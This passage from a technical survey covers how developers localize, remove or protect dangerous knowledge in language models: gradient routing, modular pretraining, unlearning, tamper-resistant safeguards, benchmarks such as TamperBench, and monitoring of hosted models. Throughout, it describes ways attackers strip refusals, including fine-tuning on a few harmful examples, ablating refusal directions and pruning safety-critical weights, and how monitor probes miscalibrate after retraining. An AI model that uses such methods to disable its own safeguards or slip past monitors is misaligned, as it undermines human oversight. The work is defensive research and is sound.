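Developers can avoid searching for where a model stores certain knowledge by choosing the location before training. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the model's error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set some of these gradients to zero, depending on the training text, so that a given text can change only a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part after training should remove what the model learned from the text.

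In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed the learning signal for the word "California" to a single value of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a 20-layer model. After training, the words most closely aligned with that value included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. It matters because developers can't label every dangerous document, and absorption puts some of the knowledge from unlabelled documents in the same removable part.

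Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic developed this into selective gradient masking. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology, and trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia:

| Training text | Change during training | What the text can update |
|---|---|---|
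| Labelled as biology | Set the gradients of all other weights to zero | Only the reserved part |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Switch off the reserved part | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | None | Everything |

The second rule teaches the model to work without the reserved part. The researchers deleted that part after training, and then retrained the model on a mixture with biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had learned the subject normally:

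| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology text, 3.7% of its 3.7 billion tokens. Recovery after gradient masking therefore took about two-thirds of that amount of biology text, compared with a tenth after RMU. Gradient masking also slightly reduced the model's general ability, by as much as training with 5–6% less compute would. This general loss may explain part of the resistance to relearning, because late in retraining the model behaved like a somewhat undertrained one that had never seen the biology articles.

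Absorption was strong in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. When the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues treat both experiments as a proof of concept. The models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities, such as WMDP, to be meaningful, so the experiments measured only how well the models predict text.

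*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that gives each subject its own small, removable MLP module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and a developer could serve different combinations of them from one model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had about the same effect as never training on the subject.

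Roland and colleagues also retrained an 800-million-parameter model on half a million tokens of each removed subject. This restored most of the knowledge removed by a conventional unlearning method, but removing modules resisted retraining about as well as leaving out the data. They caution that with much more retraining, even a model that had never seen the data would learn part of the subject.

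### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move the dangerous knowledge in such a model into parts they could delete. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model used more on dangerous text than on ordinary text. In further training, dangerous text updated only the new experts, ordinary text updated only the original ones, and both updated the router. The researchers then deleted the new experts and applied a light version of RMU to the rest.

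The best-known comparison favours the new method. After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's score on the biology part of WMDP rose from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best of nine conventional methods, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% with the new one. However, the researchers fine-tuned their model with the new experts attached and deleted them afterwards. The developer can do this before release, but people who download the public model can't, because they don't have the experts.

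Their other results include a fairer test, in which they fine-tuned the public model directly. This table gives accuracy on the biology questions:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
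| The same RMU settings on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| That model after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning restored accuracy almost exactly to its level before RMU. The simplest explanation is that RMU had only suppressed the remaining knowledge, while the knowledge in the deleted experts was gone. Gemma 4 fits this explanation less well, since some of RMU's effect survived fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data had no life-science sections, so the models probably didn't relearn much of the missing biology from it.

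With the same retraining budget, deleting the experts left accuracy about 16 percentage points lower than RMU alone did, but the models still answered more than half of the questions correctly. The advantage over RMU was smaller for cybersecurity, at 2 to 9 points. Removing biology knowledge also lowered the three models' MMLU scores by 4 to 6 points before fine-tuning, mostly in biology and health subjects.

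### Single facts and broad skills

Localization is most promising for individual facts that the model looks up in a few known layers, before its processing splits into separate routes for different kinds of answer. An edit in those layers can affect all of the routes at once. An athlete's sport is a good example, because the model can't work it out from general knowledge, and knowing other athletes' sports helps little.

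A broad skill has no single place where the model looks it up. Programming, for instance, combines many facts with general reasoning, and the model may rebuild missing pieces from what remains. Guo and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they made a model forget every basketball player and then retrained it on half of them. It answered correctly for all the others, because the same answer applied to everyone. Deeb and Roger similarly say that their test doesn't suit skills such as coding, because learning one half of the material helps with the other. This makes it harder to measure whether a skill is gone.

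How well unlearning works also depends on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the knowledge the model should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that represented the two more separately lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. Training can encourage this separation, but Roland and colleagues note that a clean split may be impossible when a dangerous ability consists largely of useful ones.

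For a broad subject, the better-supported options are to keep the knowledge in a removable part of the model from the start of training or to leave the data out. Both require the developer to know in advance what to remove, and a user can still put the missing information into the prompt. This attack already works against models trained on filtered data, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be just as vulnerable.

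## Whether a bottleneck can make safeguards resist tampering

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model or edit it directly, so its safeguards have to survive those changes. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining on ten to a hundred harmful examples can remove a model's refusals.

No safeguard can survive unlimited changes, because someone with enough money could train a new model without it. Tamper resistance is better understood as the amount of effort needed to remove a safeguard. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) measures this effort as the number of training steps an attacker needs to push a harmfulness score above a chosen threshold. The paper also requires that the model keep its other abilities, that the defence work against harmful data the developer didn't use,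 and that people still be able to retrain the model for harmless purposes.

### One route or five

The properties that make a bottleneck useful to a developer also make it useful to an attacker. Suppose model A refuses harmful requests because of a signal on a single route, while model B has five independent routes, any one of which is enough to make it refuse. An attacker could stop model A from refusing by blocking one route, but would have to block all five in model B.

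In model A, the developer can read the signal in one place and confirm that refusals stop when it is blocked. An attacker can find the same place and block the signal there. In model B, the attacker has to disable all five routes, and with an independent 80% chance of success on each, the chance of disabling all five is 33%.

But model B is harder to verify. As with the OR gate, blocking one route at a time changes nothing, and testing every combination takes 31 experiments. If a later update accidentally breaks four of the routes, the model will still refuse, so the developer can't tell from its behaviour that only one is left.

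Redundancy also helps less against retraining than the 33% suggests. All five routes write to the same residual stream and affect the same output, so retraining can strengthen a competing contribution until it outweighs all five, without changing any of them.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports a real trade-off of this kind. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during safety training so that it learns to refuse anyway. The researchers expected this to spread refusal over more directions, but it concentrated refusal mainly in two. The resulting model was somewhat more robust to ablation of refusal directions taken from other models, but more vulnerable to ablation of its own. (Varied refusal openings, described earlier, seem to have the opposite effect.)

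### Freezing the layers that matter

If safety depends on a small part of a model's weights, freezing that part during retraining might preserve the safeguards. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored how much each weight in Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered only for refusing. Removing them raised the success rate of attacks from 0 to over 90%, with little effect on other abilities. Freezing them protected the model only against minor changes. Wei and colleagues suggest that retraining may create new pathways around the original mechanism.

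Lee and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They retrained six models on 100 harmful examples, which nearly eliminated refusals. They then replaced each retrained model's activations at one layer with those of the original model, to find the shallowest layer where this restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this was around layer 15.

Freezing the layers up to that depth did not preserve refusal. When the researchers froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the retraining, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% originally, and patching now restored refusal only from layers 27–28. The other five models also refused almost no harmful requests. Freezing "safety layers" that an earlier study had identified in four further models left refusal at 0–19%. The researchers had correctly located a place where patching could restore refusal, but retraining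 could still disrupt refusal in later layers.

In all six models, freezing did reduce the number of answers that a separate classifier rated unsafe, partly because many answers now included warnings. Freezing also preserved refusal in Llama when the training data contained five or ten harmful examples, but not when it contained 25.

### Reinforcing a few directions

LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens the changes that safety training made instead of freezing them. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, subtract each weight matrix before safety training from the same matrix afterwards. They find the few directions that account for most of this difference, ΔW, and add more of that part:

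W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · (part of ΔW in the top k directions)

The LoX paper used k = 6, the smallest number of directions that preserved the effect of safety training, and α = 1.25, which multiplies the change along those directions by 2.25. Suppose safety training adds 1 unit along a direction and later retraining subtracts 0.9. An ordinary model is left with 0.1 units, while a LoX model starts at 2.25 and is left with 1.35.

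In a version of LLaMA-2-7B, LoX reduced the success rate of harmful requests after malicious retraining from 63% to 9%. After retraining on harmless instructions, LoX reduced the rate from 52% to 7%. In the hardest of five tests, it reduced the rate only from 84% to 42%. LoX barely changed the model's accuracy on school mathematics after retraining on that subject.

LoX strengthens an existing route without adding another, so in the simple example a larger change would still cancel it. Perin and colleagues think LoX works by moving the weights to a flatter region, where small changes damage safety less. But *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work in which models stayed safe under random changes to their weights within such a region, while fine-tuning moved the weights out of it.

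### Scrambling harmful representations

Circuit breakers and representation noising target a model's activations instead of its refusals. The method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to their original values, while keeping its activations on harmless text the same. This is meant to disrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it.

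Representation noising pushes the activations towards random noise. Its training loss has three parts:

loss = error on harmless text + α · (distance of harmful activations from noise) − β · error on harmful text

The noise term relies on the data processing inequality, which implies that later layers can't restore information the noise has removed. Rosati and colleagues found that the other two terms alone left the harmful representations largely intact, so they apply the noise term layer by layer. They attribute the method's success to this "depth", which is nearly the opposite of relying on a single bottleneck.

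In the original tests on Llama 2, retraining on 10,000 harmful examples raised the average harmfulness score from 0.05 to at least 0.72 without a defence, but to at most 0.13 with representation noising. Later tests were much less favourable, as the comparisons below show. The inequality applies to the weights the developer releases, but retraining changes those weights, and the new ones can compute something else.

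### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, or Tampering Attack Resistance, makes the attacker part of the training process. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has a safeguard. They repeatedly simulate an attack of 64 training steps, measure how badly the safeguard fails afterwards, and adjust the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. The objective to minimise is

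λ₁ · (average safeguard failure after an attack) + λ₂ · (loss on harmless text)

The results depended on how training measured the attacker's failure. When training rewarded high error on dangerous text, the model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the error then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word worked throughout the attack.

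They tested Llama-3-8B on the biology questions in WMDP, the weapons-related test introduced earlier, before and after 26 attacks. Most of these used 500 training steps:

| | Biology, before | Biology, after | Other subjects, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR kept most of the knowledge inaccessible, but the model's scores on other subjects fell by over 12 percentage points. The results for refusal were weaker. After retraining, attacks succeeded 64% of the time against TAR, 73% against ordinary refusal training, 75% against representation noising and 85% against circuit breakers.

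### Making retraining unstable

Spectral methods leave the model's outputs unchanged but are meant to make any retraining fail. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 1. A developer could write that 1 as 1,000 × 0.001. The output is the same, but increasing the second factor by 0.001 doubles the output. With a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to that factor is a million times higher, so training stays stable only with a learning rate about a million times smaller.

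Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, do this to whole weight matrices with a method called SpecDef. It multiplies a matrix's largest singular values and inserts another layer that cancels the effect. They also compared several defences under ordinary retraining on biology. The table shows the results at the highest of five learning rates:

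| Defence | Average steps to exceed 60% on WMDP biology questions |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| RMU | 23 |
| Circuit breakers | 23 |
| Representation noising | 33 |
| TAR | 66 |
| SpecDef | Never, because the model broke down |

TAR made retraining several times slower here, but it still took only 66 steps. At the lowest learning rate, the model stayed near 31% for 510 steps, so testing only that rate would have made TAR look almost unbreakable.

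SpecDef barely changed the model's benchmark scores. However, Rosati and colleagues proved that a skilled attacker can undo this kind of protection using resources that grow only linearly with the model's size. SpecDef also slows all retraining, including harmless retraining, so it doesn't meet the requirement that people can still adapt the model.

### TamperBench

Developers of defences have used different attacks and metrics, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against the same nine kinds of tampering, ranging from retraining that accidentally weakens safeguards to deliberate attacks on weights or activations. It tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack.

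They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures how fully an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack could seem successful even if it left the model too damaged to be useful.

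Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence, and the researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR did best, but no defence held up well:

| Defence | Harmfulness after deliberate tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, published model | Worst case (over all attacks) fell from 0.88 to 0.76 | Fell from about 45% to 18% |
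| T-Vaccine and CTRL | Average still at least 0.70 on Llama models | Fell from 38–46% to 7–9% |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breakers | Average unchanged at 0.85 | Unchanged at about 45% |
| Booster, RSN-Tune and SDD | Average within 0.04 of the undefended models | Fell by 14 points for Booster on one model |

MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a score of 7–9% is no better than guessing. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack. After tuning, Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B.

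TamperBench's main tests cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, though models with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to tamper with in smaller tests. It evaluated only defences that make a model refuse, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

### A part that is expensive to rebuild

Refusal is easy to remove because the model already has the dangerous knowledge, and the attacker only has to get the model to stop refusing to use it. A bottleneck would offer more protection if the dangerous ability depended on a part that the developer deletes before release, because the attacker would then have to rebuild that part.

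How hard it is to rebuild a deleted part depends partly on how much the part contained. Someone can estimate a single direction from a few hundred prompts, but replacing a module that held most of a model's knowledge of virology would require training the model on virology again. The difficulty also depends on what remains, because deleting the part achieves little if the rest of the model can perform the task another way.

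Selective gradient masking, described in the previous section, comes closest to meeting both conditions, because relearning biology afterwards took about as much text as it did for a model that had never been trained on the subject. At best, therefore, a bottleneck resists tampering about as well as leaving the knowledge out of training.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on dangerous biology. One version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

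The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the other defences tested could withstand. Even retraining on text unrelated to biology quickly disabled circuit breakers, but it didn't change what the filtered models knew. Each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

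Filtering depends on finding the right documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter that found 98% of the targeted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, and proposes removing individual tokens rather than whole documents. A removable module can tolerate some labelling errors through absorption, and the developer can keep it for trusted users. Filtering is simpler and doesn't depend on confining the knowledge to a module.

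Developers can also use the filtered text to train against the unwanted knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that increased the model's error on some of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical research text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did:

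| Method, with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and training against them | 2.09 million |

The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Some of the retraining probably taught the models the style of research papers rather than medicine, because they had been pretrained on web pages. The model in the last row eventually did no worse on medical questions than the one trained with token filtering.

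Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether missing information guarantees slow relearning. If a model has learned every feature it needs for a task but its last layer is set to zero, its output carries no information about the answer, yet one training step could restore the ability.

They also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Two models can give identical outputs even though their weights respond differently to training. Adjusting for this nearly eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage. After 293 steps of training on WMDP, it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On questions that weren't used in training, it scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 60%, but that difference is uncertain because there were only three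 runs. Part of the original resistance therefore seems to come from how the weights were arranged. This test was much shorter and used benchmark questions, so it doesn't show that the filtered model can learn the whole subject equally fast.

A model that stays ignorant of a subject can still use information someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breakers prevented this in models that an attacker had not retrained, but no combination of defences held up when an attacker could both supply the information and retrain the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls tamper-resistant protection against this use of supplied information an unsolved problem. It also notes that nobody has directly tested whether large models without background knowledge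 are worse at finding and using information on complex tasks.

### Hosted models

When a developer hosts a model, users can send it prompts but can't edit its internals. A bottleneck therefore doesn't have to resist tampering, and the developer can benefit from a mechanism that is easy to read. For example, users couldn't edit the safety bit described earlier, so attackers would have to find a prompt that avoids triggering it.

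Some developers also let customers retrain hosted models. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences acting during or after retraining require control over the process, which a host has and the publisher of an open model doesn't. A host can, for example, freeze layers. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Llama, freezing kept the refusal rate at 74–92% when 5% of a customer's examples were harmful, and the model still learned the customer's task. When 15% were harmful, the rate fell to 8–14%, so freezing protects better against accidental contamination than against a customer who deliberately includes harmful data.

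The host also has to recalibrate its monitors after retraining. Lee and colleagues' probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the damaged models, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995. But the scores had shifted so much that the old threshold gave an accuracy of 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts improved accuracy in many cases.

Hosting also makes it easier to combine defences. Activation vectors often become much longer when a circuit breaker triggers, so a monitor could detect this and stop the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and give trusted users access to it through a separate database. These arrangements depend on keeping the weights secret, because anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model without the host's monitors, just as if the developer had published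 it.
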